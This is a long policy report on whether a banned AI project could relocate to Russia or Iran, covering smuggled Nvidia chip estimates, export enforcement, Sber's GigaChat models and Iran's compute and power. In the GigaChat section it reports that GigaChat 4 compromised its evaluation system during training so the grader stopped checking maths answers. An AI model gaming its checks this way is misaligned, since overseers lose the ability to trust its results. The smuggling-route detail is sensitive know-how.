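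The indictment specifies only one amount that reached China, $510 million worth of servers in April and May 2025. It also alleges that most of the intermediary's orders went there, so Epoch AI assumes a total between $1.25 billion and the full $2.5 billion. No court had ruled on these accusations when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026.

The evidence on Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, is weaker. According to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors at the company's sites. That leaves 50,000 unaccounted for, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents. They may be in China, but the gap does not show where they are, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went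 there.

Without Supermicro and Megaspeed, the alleged cases total only about 30,000 H100-equivalents. The true total is probably much larger, judging by the resale evidence. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips had entered China in about three months, and the B200 was the most sought after and most widely available. A conviction or acquittal in the Supermicro case would still change the estimate substantially.

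### Two other estimates

The earliest detailed estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It gives a median of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS calculated that at the median, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year. It also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

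*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, puts smuggled chips at 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, out of an estimated 2.8 million that China could use. That total includes about a million in foreign data centres that Chinese firms rent. The 90% interval for the smuggled chips is about 194,000 to 1.3 million. After a single indictment, in the Supermicro case, became public, the author raised the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 alone by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000.

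All three estimates overlap, but this is weak confirmation because they are not independent. ChinaTalk adopted the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based its resale model on CNAS's. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s and similar models, each of which counts as more than two H100s.

### Enough for a frontier run, if someone gathered them

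At 40% utilisation, 660,000 H100-equivalents in one cluster could complete a training run of Grok 4's size in 22 days. A run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the rough guess for the largest models of 2026, would take 57 days. At the low end of the interval, 290,000 H100-equivalents, the larger run would take a little over four months. By this measure, China has smuggled in enough hardware to train a frontier model. The smuggled stock is slightly larger than what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025.

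There is no sign that anyone has gathered the chips at one site. The sellers described by *The New York Times* dealt in orders of 200 to 300 chips, with one of 2,000, and CNAS cites an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million. Running the whole stock at one site would require between 570 MW and 1,150 MW, depending on the age of the chips. The site would be one of the largest AI data centres in the world and hard to hide from satellites. ChinaTalk doubts how much of the smuggled hardware is usable in large clusters, because Nvidia would not service it. It is unclear how well other engineers can repair it.

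But a banned project would not need the whole stock. The table compares its needs with the two cases, using the nine-month targets worked out earlier. The lower price is what Shreya charged per chip, including the server, and the higher is the $50,000 per chip in the order that CNAS cites.

| Aim | H100s needed | Compared with Shreya's shipments | Share of Epoch AI's median for China | Cost of servers |
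|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training on its own weights (invented example) | 4,300 | half | under 1% | $140 million to $215 million |
| Match a 2025-class model | 54,000 | 6 times | 8% | $1.8 billion to $2.7 billion |
| Frontier run of 2026 | 140,000 | 16 times | 21% | $4.6 billion to $7 billion |

### Could a smaller buyer do the same?

China's smuggled supply serves a large market. CNAS found that only two of the 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025, and whose hardware was known, had used Chinese chips. So many customers can support dozens of dealers, and arresting one does not end the supply. A relocated project in Iran or North Korea might be almost the only customer for chips on this scale. Its dealers would then depend on one buyer, and losing one or two dealers could halt the project's supply.

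But smugglers can supply a single determined customer well. Shreya's trade delivered about 1,800 chips a month while it lasted. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling into China in 2024 is 169,000 chips, or about 14,000 a month, so one Indian drug company was supplying Russia at about an eighth of that rate. At Shreya's pace, Russia would have needed two and a half years to collect 54,000 chips and more than six and a half to collect 140,000. The total flow into Russia may have been larger, since Bloomberg examined only some of the companies involved. If journalists had found only a quarter of the chips, as Epoch AI assumes for China, the total for those months would be about 36,000, but one case is far too little to support such a calculation.

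According to Epoch AI, Chinese law does not forbid selling chips under US export controls, and sellers advertise in public. This makes resale easier in China. Buyers can compare prices, and companies can sell chips they no longer need. Russia has at least some open trade too, since Main Chain advertised itself as an importer. The Chinese market could also supply neighbouring countries. A Russian or North Korean buyer who found a willing seller in Shenzhen would not have to get chips out of Malaysia or Singapore, and the main obstacle would be any restrictions Beijing chose to enforce. Russian companies have also bought Chinese-made chips, which are a separate source.

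Russia can probably afford the servers for a 2025-class model, which would cost roughly six to nine times what it paid Shreya. It also had rupees to spend in India. David O'Sullivan, the EU's chief sanctions official, told reporters in 2024 that Russia had accumulated a "huge volume of rupees" from its oil sales, which he saw as the reason for the rise in Indian shipments of battlefield goods. North Korea would find the servers much harder to afford. If it spent all the $450 million to $800 million that its workers abroad are thought to have earned in 2025, it could buy between 9,000 and 16,000 H100s at the Chinese price. Iran's national AI platform gives some evidence of the prices Iranian buyers face.

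Russia has also obtained restricted goods through several trading centres. Dendrinou and Nardelli (2024) reported that India had become the second-biggest supplier of restricted technology to Russia, after China, with exports above $60 million in each of two months of 2024. Shreya's servers alone averaged about $60 million a month, so a single company may account for much of India's rise. Bloomberg had earlier found that most restricted goods entered Russia through countries such as China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The Treasury's October 2024 list includes Afox, a Hong Kong company that had sent Russian government contractors more than $100 million worth of data-processing machines, drives and circuits. Judging by the Treasury's description, these were mostly ordinary electronics, and there is no evidence that they included AI servers.

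Smugglers supplying China have a cover that the three sanctioned states cannot copy, because most business between China and its neighbours is lawful, including the rental of AI servers abroad to most Chinese customers. A Malaysian data centre full of Chinese tenants and Nvidia chips therefore looks normal, whereas a shipment of a thousand AI servers to a company that mainly trades with Tehran would look suspicious to any bank that checked it.

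### How exposed the middlemen are

Secondary sanctions have already changed what some Indian companies do. The Indian law firm JSA (2025) counts more than 80 Indian entities under them, including the 21 that the United States added in October 2024. After the United States sanctioned the Russian oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil in October 2025, major Indian refiners stopped importing Russian oil or reviewed their purchases, according to Clifford Chance's *Red Flags and Blacklists* (2025). Indian law had not changed, but the refiners acted to protect their business with the international banks and customers they depend on.

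Chambers and Partners' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) also reports that India still does not enforce US or EU sanctions, but that Indian companies increasingly write protections against them into contracts and internal rules. The threat of sanctions works best on large firms with a lot of Western business. A small exporter that earns most of its money in Russia has less to lose, and a single such exporter delivered 1,111 servers. A host would need about 6,750 servers for 54,000 chips. That would require a bigger supplier or several small ones, and either would be more likely to be noticed.

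Governments along the route can also change their minds. In March 2025 the Malaysian trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said that Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country (Fortune, 2025). That month Singapore was investigating a suspected fraud involving servers sent to Malaysia. Its law minister said nobody knew for certain whether the servers had stayed there (Fortune, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*, 2025). Prosecutors later valued the transactions at $390 million.

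Malaysian investigators found no evidence that the servers had reached the data centre that supposedly bought them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *No evidence of AI chip smuggling, says Tengku Zafrul* (2025). The minister said they had found no evidence of smuggling either. In July 2025 his ministry nevertheless imposed immediate controls on the export, transhipment and transit of high-performance American AI chips, according to The Vibes' *MITI finds no evidence of AI chip smuggling, says Tengku Zafrul*. Bloomberg's records traced most of Shreya's servers to Malaysia, so the same shipments would now need to pass both Malaysian and American checks.

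### Enforcement and chip location checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces US export controls, is small for the task. In June 2025 its annual budget was $191 million. CNAS calculated that smugglers had probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year for enforcement. The White House had asked Congress for $313 million for the bureau in the 2026 financial year. CNAS supported the request and argued that fines would probably cover the cost, since several 2024 cases could each have brought penalties of more than $200 million.

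Enforcement had become more visible by April 2026. Epoch AI thought the recent disruption of several large smuggling operations might reduce the flow of chips into China. It also pointed to the long gap between BIS's hold on Supermicro's shipments to the intermediary and the indictment that made the case public. Washington had also relaxed some of its controls on sales to China, at least on paper. Chinese companies have less reason to smuggle if they can buy more chips legally, but buyers in Russia and Iran do not have that option.

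Several proposals would make missing chips easier to find. CNAS suggested that BIS require notice whenever a controlled chip changes hands abroad, and that Congress pay whistleblowers who report violations. A bipartisan group of senators had introduced a bill for such payments in April 2025. The most ambitious proposal is for chip designers to add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. BIS could make regular proof a condition of export, and CNAS argues that it could do this through its existing licensing process.

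One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server at a known place sends a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. A server in Mumbai could therefore confirm that a chip was nearby, and so not in Moscow, about 5,000 kilometres away.

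Such checks would do little about the H100s already in Russia and China, because their owners would have to install the software in an update they have strong reasons to refuse. For new chips, a missed check would raise an alarm but would not recover the hardware. Against an AI haven, the checks would mainly help to expose a supplier early. Shreya averaged about 220 servers a month, so monthly checks that covered Russia as well as China could have revealed the trade after the first few hundred servers, if BIS had had the staff to follow up and the Indian authorities had been willing to act.

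## Sber's GigaChat and the limits of Russian AI

Several Russian companies have trained large AI models despite sanctions. Sber, the country's biggest bank, has the most state support. Russia's finance ministry owns half of Sber plus one share, and Sber holds almost a third of Russian banking assets, according to a company press release, *Sber Unveils Next Generation of GigaChat 4* (BusinessWire India, 2026). If state backing can make up for a shortage of chips anywhere in Russia, it should do so at Sber. Its GigaChat models are large and have improved quickly, but Sber's own tests put them behind the best Chinese models on long tasks. A project that relocated to Russia could close that gap at once by bringing a better model, but developing that model further would soon require more chips than Sber appears to have.

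### Russian training, Chinese designs

Sber trains its GigaChat models from scratch rather than continuing to train someone else's open model. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by the developers, presents the original GigaChat models as the first family designed and trained from scratch for Russian. Since November 2025, Sber has published the weights of its largest models, so outsiders can download and test them.

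All the large GigaChat models use mixture of experts, a design that divides the weights into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. The computing needed for a token depends on these active weights, so a model with 700 billion weights can take about as much computing to train as an ordinary one with 40 billion.

| Model | Released | Total weights | Active weights | Sber's own comparison with DeepSeek's models |
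|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | November 2025 | 702 billion | 36 billion | Behind the March 2025 version of V3 |
| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | March 2026 | 702 billion | 36 billion | Slightly ahead of the same V3 |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | July 2026 | 432 billion | 28 billion | Slightly behind V3.2 |
| GigaChat 4 | November 2026 | 708 billion | 41 billion | Level with V4.1 Flash on general tasks, far behind on long programming tasks |

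GigaChat's weights are Sber's own, but much of the design comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its methods. Sber describes GigaChat 3 as inspired by DeepSeek V3. *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a quarter of GigaChat 4's layers use DeepSeek's technique for processing long texts efficiently. Sber has also made its own changes. Version 3.5 was about 40% smaller than its predecessor and scored better on most of Sber's tests.

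Yandex, Russia's largest search company, has built at least one model by further training a foreign one, which is cheaper than training from scratch. In October 2025 it introduced a model with 235 billion weights for its Alice assistant. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a paper on a newer and smaller Yandex model, explains that Yandex made the earlier one by training Alibaba's open Qwen3 on several trillion more tokens, with an emphasis on Russian. Because the model has 22 billion active weights, training it on three trillion more tokens would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, or a fiftieth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

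### Scores against Chinese and American models

In early 2025 Russian models were far behind American ones. According to Dubow (2025) in The Moscow Times, Sber's GigaChat MAX scored 80% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, more than a year after American models did. Its successor did better on MERA, a set of Russian-language tests. MERA's *GigaChat 2 Max* (2025) records an overall score of 0.67 and seventh place on the public leaderboard in March 2025.

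A good MERA score was a poor guide to the model's other abilities. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), by the developers of a competing Russian model, gives OpenAI's GPT-4o a MERA score of 0.642, lower than GigaChat 2 Max's, but GPT-4o did better on all six other general tests in the same table. On Russian versions of a mathematics olympiad, GigaChat 2 Max solved 10% of the 2024 problems and 6% of the 2025 ones. GPT-4o did about equally badly, while DeepSeek V3 solved around 30%.

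Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found some of Sber's figures suspicious in *Import AI 417* (Clark, 2025). On one programming test, Sber's open model scored 0.378 and its closed one 0.871, a jump he called improbably big. The closed model was much larger, which may explain some of the difference. Clark found the MERA result more believable and concluded that if GigaChat was typical of Russian models, Russia would not be competitive at the frontier.

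The evidence for 2026 is more favourable, but nearly all of it comes from Sber. The model card (the developer's published summary) for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* lists an average score of 60.1 on 15 tests, against 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2, which was by then more than half a year old. On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests whether a model can complete command-line tasks, GigaChat scored 13 and DeepSeek 29.

GigaChat 4 has the same weakness. By Sber's figures, it solved about 81% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, up from 43% for version 3.5 and 9% for version 3.1. On DeepSWE, a test with longer programming tasks, it scored 35%, compared with 74% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A model can improve on a well-known test because its developer trained it for that kind of problem, so the DeepSWE result is probably the better guide to its programming ability. Performance on long tasks also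 matters more to a banned project, which would want AI agents that can carry out research for hours without help.

Faisal notes that nobody outside Sber had tested GigaChat 4 when it came out, and that Sber did not compare it with the strongest open models, such as Kimi K3. Sber's published comparisons also left out the leading closed models.

Sber's press release lists, among GigaChat 4's abilities, that the model compromised its evaluation system during training, so that the system stopped checking the model's answers to mathematics problems and began solving the problems for it. This would worry a safety researcher, but Sber presents it as evidence of ability, which suggests that Sber would not supervise a relocated project strictly.

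Russian developers have been optimistic about the gap between their models and the frontier. Industry leaders put it at about six months in September 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025), which draws on the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Six months later, Sber's new model was only slightly ahead of a Chinese one from a year before. The gap narrowed during 2026, but open models are some months behind the best closed ones, so GigaChat was probably still about a year behind the frontier in the middle of 2026.

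### How many chips Sber needs

Sber's model cards for versions 3.1 and 3.5 do not give the number of chips used in training. But we can roughly estimate training compute by counting six operations per active weight for each token. Clark puts the training data of DeepSeek's models at around 15 trillion tokens and that of Alibaba's Qwen coding models at up to 35 trillion. If Sber used an amount in that range for GigaChat 4, the main training run took between 3.7 × 10²⁴ and 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

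That is less than half the compute used to train GPT-4, and Grok 4's training run was about 60 to 135 times larger. At 40% utilisation, between 1,200 and 2,700 H100s could complete a run of that size in three months. Sber needs more chips in total because it also runs experiments and serves customers, but training its models does not require a cluster of tens of thousands.

At least some of Sber's hardware is newer than the sanctions. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* describes a mix of stockpiled Western processors, Chinese alternatives and Russian products. But Sber trained version 3.5 entirely with 8-bit numbers, and Nvidia's best chip before the US ban of February 2022, the A100, has no circuits for that format. The H100 has them, and it went on sale after the ban. The GigaChat team also lists 32 H100s as the hardware for one of its entries on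 MERA. Sber must therefore have bought restricted chips since the ban or used someone else's, perhaps in a rented data centre abroad. Some of the chips may have been in the servers sent through India in 2024.

Spending gives a rough upper limit on how many AI chips Russia could have bought in 2025. bne IntelliNews reports that Denis Filippov, who heads the AI company MWS AI, forecast that Russian companies and government bodies would spend 170 billion rubles on AI that year, 70% of it on hardware. At the outlet's exchange rate, the hardware share is about $1.3 billion. That would buy around 40,000 H100s at the price Russia paid in 2024, or 26,000 at the Chinese smugglers' price of $50,000. The real number of AI chips was surely much lower, because the money also had to cover ordinary servers, storage and networks, although the forecast may leave out some of what Sber and Yandex buy for themselves.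 Even 40,000 chips would fall short of the 54,000 needed to match a 2025-class model in nine months.

Russian factories cannot make up the difference. In January 2026 Sber bought 41.9% of Element, Russia's largest electronics producer, for 27 billion rubles ($356 million). According to Tom's Hardware, Element accounts for roughly half of the country's microelectronics output but mostly makes parts for weapons and industry. Under its most advanced chip-making plan, Russia aims to reach 65-nanometre production by 2030, about 25 years behind the leading factories. Transistors of that size are far too large and use far too much power for a competitive AI chip. At the 2024 price, the same money would have bought about 11,000 H100s. The purchase may make sense as a long-term investment or a service to the arms industry, but it will not add to GigaChat's computing power for years.

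### Waiting for Huawei

Sber has looked to China for chips. "We are hoping we will be able to use Chinese microchips for GigaChat," its chief executive, German Gref, told Russian state television on 20 May 2026, during Vladimir Putin's visit to Beijing. *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia's GigaChat AI model* (Bryanski, 2026) reports that Gref did not specify the chips, and that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were all rushing to order the most likely candidate, Huawei's Ascend 950.

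Huawei's Ascend 950 comes in two versions. The 950PR is for inference, especially the first stage, when a model reads its input. Tom's Hardware places its inference performance between that of Nvidia's H100 and H200. The 950DT is for training and has faster memory, but in May Huawei did not expect to ship it before the last quarter of 2026. Sber would need large numbers of both to run GigaChat entirely on Chinese hardware, and so would a relocated project. Fast memory matters more when a model generates text than when it reads it, so even a project that brought a finished model would probably prefer the 950DT for reinforcement learning, which involves generating a lot of text.

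Huawei's 950PR chips are in short supply. ByteDance alone had ordered $5.6 billion worth. Huawei planned to make 750,000 in 2026, but its manufacturer, SMIC, has trouble producing enough working chips, and each one takes about eight months to make. An order of 54,000 would take 7% of the planned output. The Chinese government could probably arrange that, but it would leave fewer chips for Chinese companies.

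American pressure may be the smaller obstacle. Huawei has been under US restrictions for years, so it has less to fear from new ones than an ordinary supplier. Putin and Xi Jinping signed a declaration during the May visit calling for closer cooperation on AI. But it also supported China's proposal for a global body to govern AI, and a government that hoped to lead such a body would find it awkward to equip a project that other members had banned.

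Reports from the following months do not suggest that large deliveries had begun. Vedomosti's *ПАКи с китайскими GPU могут выйти на российский рынок в 2027 году* (2026), published in August, forecast that complete systems with Chinese AI chips would reach the Russian market in 2027, but the companies involved did not expect them to replace Nvidia's on a large scale. On 16 November, CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* still described a "microchip hunger" among Russian firms. Sber may have private arrangements that neither outlet knew about, but it would have had little reason to ask for more chips on television if it already had plenty.

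Chinese hardware can run a strong model. Huawei has published results for a machine that links 384 of its older Ascend 910C chips to run DeepSeek-R1. Clark was impressed by the engineering, though the performance figures are Huawei's own. A few such machines would let a relocated project use its model in Russia, but training its next model would take thousands of chips and a team that knew Huawei's software.

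### Electricity, buildings and interest rates

Russia exports vast quantities of oil, gas and coal but is short of electricity where companies want to build data centres. Xpert.Digital's *Putin's digital dead end* reports that a new grid connection often takes more than a year and that investors around Moscow can hardly get one. The article, from a German consultancy's blog, is openly hostile to the Russian government but takes its main figures from Russian sources. According to the energy ministry, Russia's data centres together need about one gigawatt and will need at least 2.5 by 2030. The American site at New Carlisle already has about a gigawatt for computing hardware alone.

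The blog also reports that Russian developers halted 38 data-centre projects over three years, with planned investments of 168.6 billion rubles (about €1.97 billion). It attributes the count to a study by the consulting firm Tekhexpo and the research group PKR. Between May 2023 and May 2026, the number of projects under construction fell by 41.6%, to 42.

These numbers are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. The halted projects averaged about €52 million each, so most were probably ordinary data centres for business customers. Huawei's AI site in Inner Mongolia cost about $6.4 billion. The halts mainly show that private builders could not make money at Russian interest rates. The central bank's rate reached 21% in October 2024 and was still 15% in March 2026. Borrowing costs matter less to Sber because it is the country's main lender, and a project that the Kremlin wanted would not depend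 on commercial loans.

Training also would not have to happen near Moscow, because it does not need nearby users. Xpert.Digital mentions hydropower in Siberia and local gas in Yakutia as alternatives to the crowded grids in the west. Matching a 2025-class model would take about 70 megawatts on average, or 7% of what Russia's data centres now use. Post-training on imported weights, as in the example, would take only about 5 megawatts.

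A remote site would have to compete for power with cryptocurrency miners, whose business Russia legalised in November 2024. But the state could also take over a mining site much faster than it could build a new one, because the site would already have a grid connection, transformers and a building that can remove a lot of heat. AI servers would still need better cooling and a far steadier supply of power.

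Steady power is harder to guarantee during a war. *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Russians faced petrol shortages and energy companies were paying for their own air defences. Power cuts would interrupt training, but a drone that destroyed the servers would do more lasting damage because Russia could not easily replace them. Distance would give a Siberian site some protection.

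### Emigration and the argument from institutions

Kiselev, an economist writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the main obstacles are political and more chips would not remove them. He blames the war, the sanctions and the departure of huge numbers of specialists for widening Russia's technological gap. His best example is Nebius, a Netherlands-based company set up by Arkady Volozh, the founder of Yandex. In 2025 it signed a contract worth billions of dollars to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Kiselev thinks no company inside Russia could have won that contract, even without sanctions, because a global corporation would not let Russian state agencies see its own or its customers' data.

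Nebius is a particularly serious loss for a country that might shelter an AI project, because it builds and runs AI data centres, a skill that few relocated researchers would bring. Volozh might once have done this in Russia.

Kiselev's wider argument draws on Loren Graham, a historian of Russian science at MIT. In 2016 Graham told Russian executives that their country had often developed new technologies but had always failed to turn them into successful businesses. It had weak property rights, no political competition and no independent courts. "You want the milk without the cow," he said. Kiselev finds that little has changed. Research spending as a share of the economy has barely moved since 2010, and shares in VK, a state-supported social network with hardly any competition, have lost more than 80% of their value in five years. He concludes that Russia has no realistic chance of producing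 its own OpenAI as long as a small circle holds all the power.

This explains fairly well why Russia has not produced a company like OpenAI. It is less convincing on whether Russia could shelter a foreign project. Graham's complaint was about commerce, and a banned project would not need customers or investors if the state paid for it. Kiselev also credits DeepSeek with changing the world economy, although it comes from a one-party state without independent courts. Concentrated power evidently does not prevent a country from building good AI models if it has enough engineers, money and chips.

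The Russian case depends on efficiency, state money and Chinese help. Stanislav Yezhov of the software company Astra Group told Kommersant that having to optimise algorithms for scarce hardware could become a competitive strength. Andrey Belevtsev, Sber's head of technology, said in a statement carried by Mid-East.Info that world-class AI takes massive resources and excellent research teams, and that Sber has both.

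Sber's results give the efficiency argument some support. Sber reports that its compact GigaChat 4 model, with 37 billion weights, averaged 81.1 on 14 tests, compared with 77.2 a few months earlier for version 3.5, which is more than 11 times larger. But much of the progress relies on published Chinese methods, and a halt might stop the publication of new ones.

The Russian government could afford the servers for a 2025-class model if it made them a priority, although the army, which takes roughly half of government spending by German intelligence estimates, would have first call on the money. At smugglers' prices, the servers would cost between $1.8 billion and $2.7 billion, five to eight times what Sber paid for its share of Element. Russia's budget deficit was already above 4.6 trillion rubles in the first quarter of 2026, more than the government had planned for the whole year, according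 to Xpert.Digital. The servers would add 3% to 4.5% to that deficit.

### What a relocated project could supply itself

A relocated project could supply the knowledge that Sber lacks. Its staff would know which methods worked at the frontier, and its weights would give Russia a model about a year ahead of GigaChat without a new training run. This makes V, the project's value to its host, unusually high for Russia. GigaChat 4 needs 16 H100s to run in its more compact format, so Sber evidently has machines that could run a much larger model.

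Sber's engineers also have some skills that the project might lack. They have kept training runs going for models with 700 billion weights on hardware that no manufacturer will service for them. They know which dealers can deliver and how to get by with few spare parts. Foreign researchers, many of whom would not speak the language, would need months to learn this. The host could also supply electricity for a few thousand chips, provided that the state chose the site and paid for it.

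Neither side could supply enough chips. The project could hardly bring thousands of servers through customs while its home government was trying to close it down, and it could not openly rent computing abroad. At first it would depend on what Sber and Yandex already have. The 10²⁵ FLOP of post-training in the earlier example would take about 14 months on 2,700 H100s, the upper estimate of the cluster used for GigaChat 4's three-month run, and 32 months on 1,200. During that time Sber would have to train its own models on other chips or stop training them. Ten thousand more H100s would cut the work to about three months, so a single supplier like the one in India could make a large difference to the project, though not enough to keep it level with developers who were free to go on building elsewhere.

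Weak courts, the centre of Kiselev's argument, would matter most to a team deciding whether to move to Russia. A developer's main assets are its weights and what its researchers know. Once the weights were on a Russian server, the security services could copy them in an afternoon, and the team would have no independent judge to appeal to and probably no other country to go to. The state would still need the researchers to improve the model, so they would have some bargaining power as long as they knew more than Sber's own staff.

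## Iran's national AI platform and the strike on Sharif University

Iran has tried to build a state AI system with much less money than Russia and partly with smuggled chips. The government unveiled a prototype of a national AI platform in March 2025 and announced large purchases of AI chips, but did not say how many or which kind. On 6 April 2026, during a war with the United States and Israel, an airstrike wrecked the computing centre at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, where the platform reportedly ran. Six months later, the university had received no money to rebuild the centre.

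### The platform and its unknown chips

In July 2024 the government set up a National AI Organisation under the president. The government wants Iran to be among the world's ten leading AI powers by 2032, but it has spent modestly for such an aim. bne IntelliNews' *Iran launches AI bid to close massive tech gap* reports that Iran allocated $115.6 million to AI research and development in early 2025, including $100 million in loans. Officials had earlier spoken of $20 billion, according to The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips*.

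Hossein Afshin, the vice-president for science and technology, unveiled the prototype on 15 March 2025. His office was building the platform with Sharif University, and nearly 100 researchers and specialists worked on it. Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025) lists its parts as language models, software agents and applications for various industries, all running on GPUs (graphics processing units, which include Nvidia's AI chips). The plan was to test it in 2025, open it to experts and selected companies, and release the final version in March 2026.

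Hamidreza Rabiei, who heads a research institute involved in the project, said the platform did not depend on any foreign service and would keep working if the internet was cut off. The platform could still contain foreign open models.

*AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*, by the American security company Recorded Future, describes an 88-day internet blackout that began on 8 January 2026, during mass protests. A platform on the domestic network is useful during a blackout, but a foreign research team in Tehran could lose contact with colleagues and access to new papers and software updates for months.

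The chips are harder to trace than the software. When Afshin announced plans for Iran's first GPU data centre, Data Center Dynamics' *Iran plans GPU data center to host national AI system* noted that it was unclear which chips the facility would use. CISTC's *VP* (2025), on an Iranian government site, reports him saying that his office had spent a significant part of its resources on GPUs in the Iranian year that ended in March 2025, and that 12 universities and nearly 20 companies were already connected to the platform.

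In August 2025 Afshin said his office had the necessary equipment and would have a national "GPU farm" running by late September, according to Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September*. ANA's *VP* (2025), which reported the announcement on 12 August, gives early October as the date.

No independent source has confirmed that the farm opened, and one Iranian claim suggests that it had little modern hardware to offer. On 27 October 2025, Amirkabir University of Technology's *The High Performance Computing Research Center (HPCRC)* (2025) described the centre, also in Tehran, as the country's only public provider of Nvidia H200s. The H200, which went on sale in 2024, is a version of the H100 with more memory. If the claim is true, the national farm was late, closed to the public or equipped with other chips. The university does not say how many H200s it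 has, but at least a few recent Nvidia chips had evidently reached Iran.

Some of Sharif's own chips were probably old. After the strike, the university's president, Masoud Tajrishi, complained that officials were valuing the losses at book prices, on the grounds that a server or GPU had already run for ten years. He may have meant ten years only as an example. Nvidia's main data-centre chip of 2016, the P100, has about a fiftieth of the H100's peak speed, so a room full of chips that old would add little to a modern training run.

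### Three times the world price

Iranian buyers have searched grey markets for Nvidia's chips and paid three times the world price, according to The National. Shreya's sales to Russia averaged $32,500 per H100, including the server, so an Iranian buyer paying three times as much might pay roughly $97,500. This estimate may be too high, because Russia had probably paid more than the world price.

| Aim | H100s needed | Cost at $97,500 each | Compared with Iran's AI allocation of early 2025 |
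|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a 2023-class model | 2,100 | $205 million | 1.8 times |
| Post-training on its own weights (invented example) | 4,300 | $420 million | 3.6 times |
| Match a 2025-class model | 54,000 | $5.3 billion | 46 times |
| Frontier run of 2026 | 140,000 | $13.7 billion | 118 times |

Iran's whole AI allocation would have bought about 1,200 H100s at this price. Post-training on that many chips would take about 32 months in the earlier example. Iran's government pays for missiles and drones, so it could probably find $420 million for a project it valued highly. Raising $5.3 billion would be much harder, and so would finding sellers, since the known Iranian trade is in small lots. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told The National that Iran could smuggle "small batches of legacy chips" but would fall further behind the Gulf states, which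 buy Nvidia's newest systems legally.

The war has probably made smuggling harder. Iran International, drawing on a European Union report, names the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as the main source of hardware for Iran's AI systems, followed by China, Turkey and India. Iran has since bombed the UAE, and the US Navy has blockaded Iranian ports. Hardware can still arrive overland through Turkey, or by air if China is willing to allow it.

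If an AI project in Iran could not smuggle in enough hardware, it could not easily rent computing power instead. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the largest Western cloud companies, do not serve Iranian customers. A Chinese provider could serve them if Beijing agreed. Chinese and Iranian ministers promised in May 2025 to cooperate more closely on AI, according to Recorded Future, but the Chinese technology known to be in use in Iran is mostly for monitoring people and internet traffic.

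Iranians can still reach some foreign AI models. OpenAI and Google have caught Iranian state hackers using ChatGPT and Gemini to research targets, write malware and draft deceptive messages. Google published its report in February 2026, almost a year after the national platform launched, so the platform had not replaced foreign models even for the state's own hackers. A relocated project would give Iran a strong model that no foreign company could switch off, so V, the project's value to its host, is high for Iran as well.

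### An electricity shortage of 25,000 megawatts

In the summer of 2025, Iran was short of about 25,000 MW of electricity, according to Umud Shokri, an energy specialist writing for the Stimson Center. Demand had grown twice as fast as supply since 2018, and the transmission network lost up to 13% of the power it carried. In May 2025 the interior ministry ordered heavy industry to cut its electricity use by 90%. Tehran and other areas had abrupt blackouts, and the government declared 23 July a public holiday to save electricity and water during a heat wave.

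A banned AI project would add very little to this shortage. Matching a 2025-class model would take about 70 MW on average, or 0.3% of the shortfall, and the post-training example would take about 5 MW. Despite its blackouts, Iran also exports electricity, mostly to Iraq and Afghanistan, and in 2024 it exported 5.2 terawatt-hours, an average of roughly 590 MW. The government could supply the project by exporting slightly less, though it would lose some hard currency.

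Keeping the supply steady is harder. A few large diesel generators could power a 5 MW site during a blackout, but backing up 70 MW would take a small power station. Soliman argues that Iran lacks the reliable generation, modern grid and cooling systems that large data centres require. He is probably right about sites of hundreds of megawatts, like those of the leading American companies, but his objection is much weaker for a project of a few thousand chips.

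Iran's electricity situation is less clear after the 2026 war. According to Iran International, the country faces a postwar winter with a third of its gas capacity lost. This is serious because more than 90% of Iran's electricity comes from plants that burn fuel, mostly gas. But the bombing also badly damaged steel and petrochemical works, which were among the largest users of power, so demand may have fallen too.

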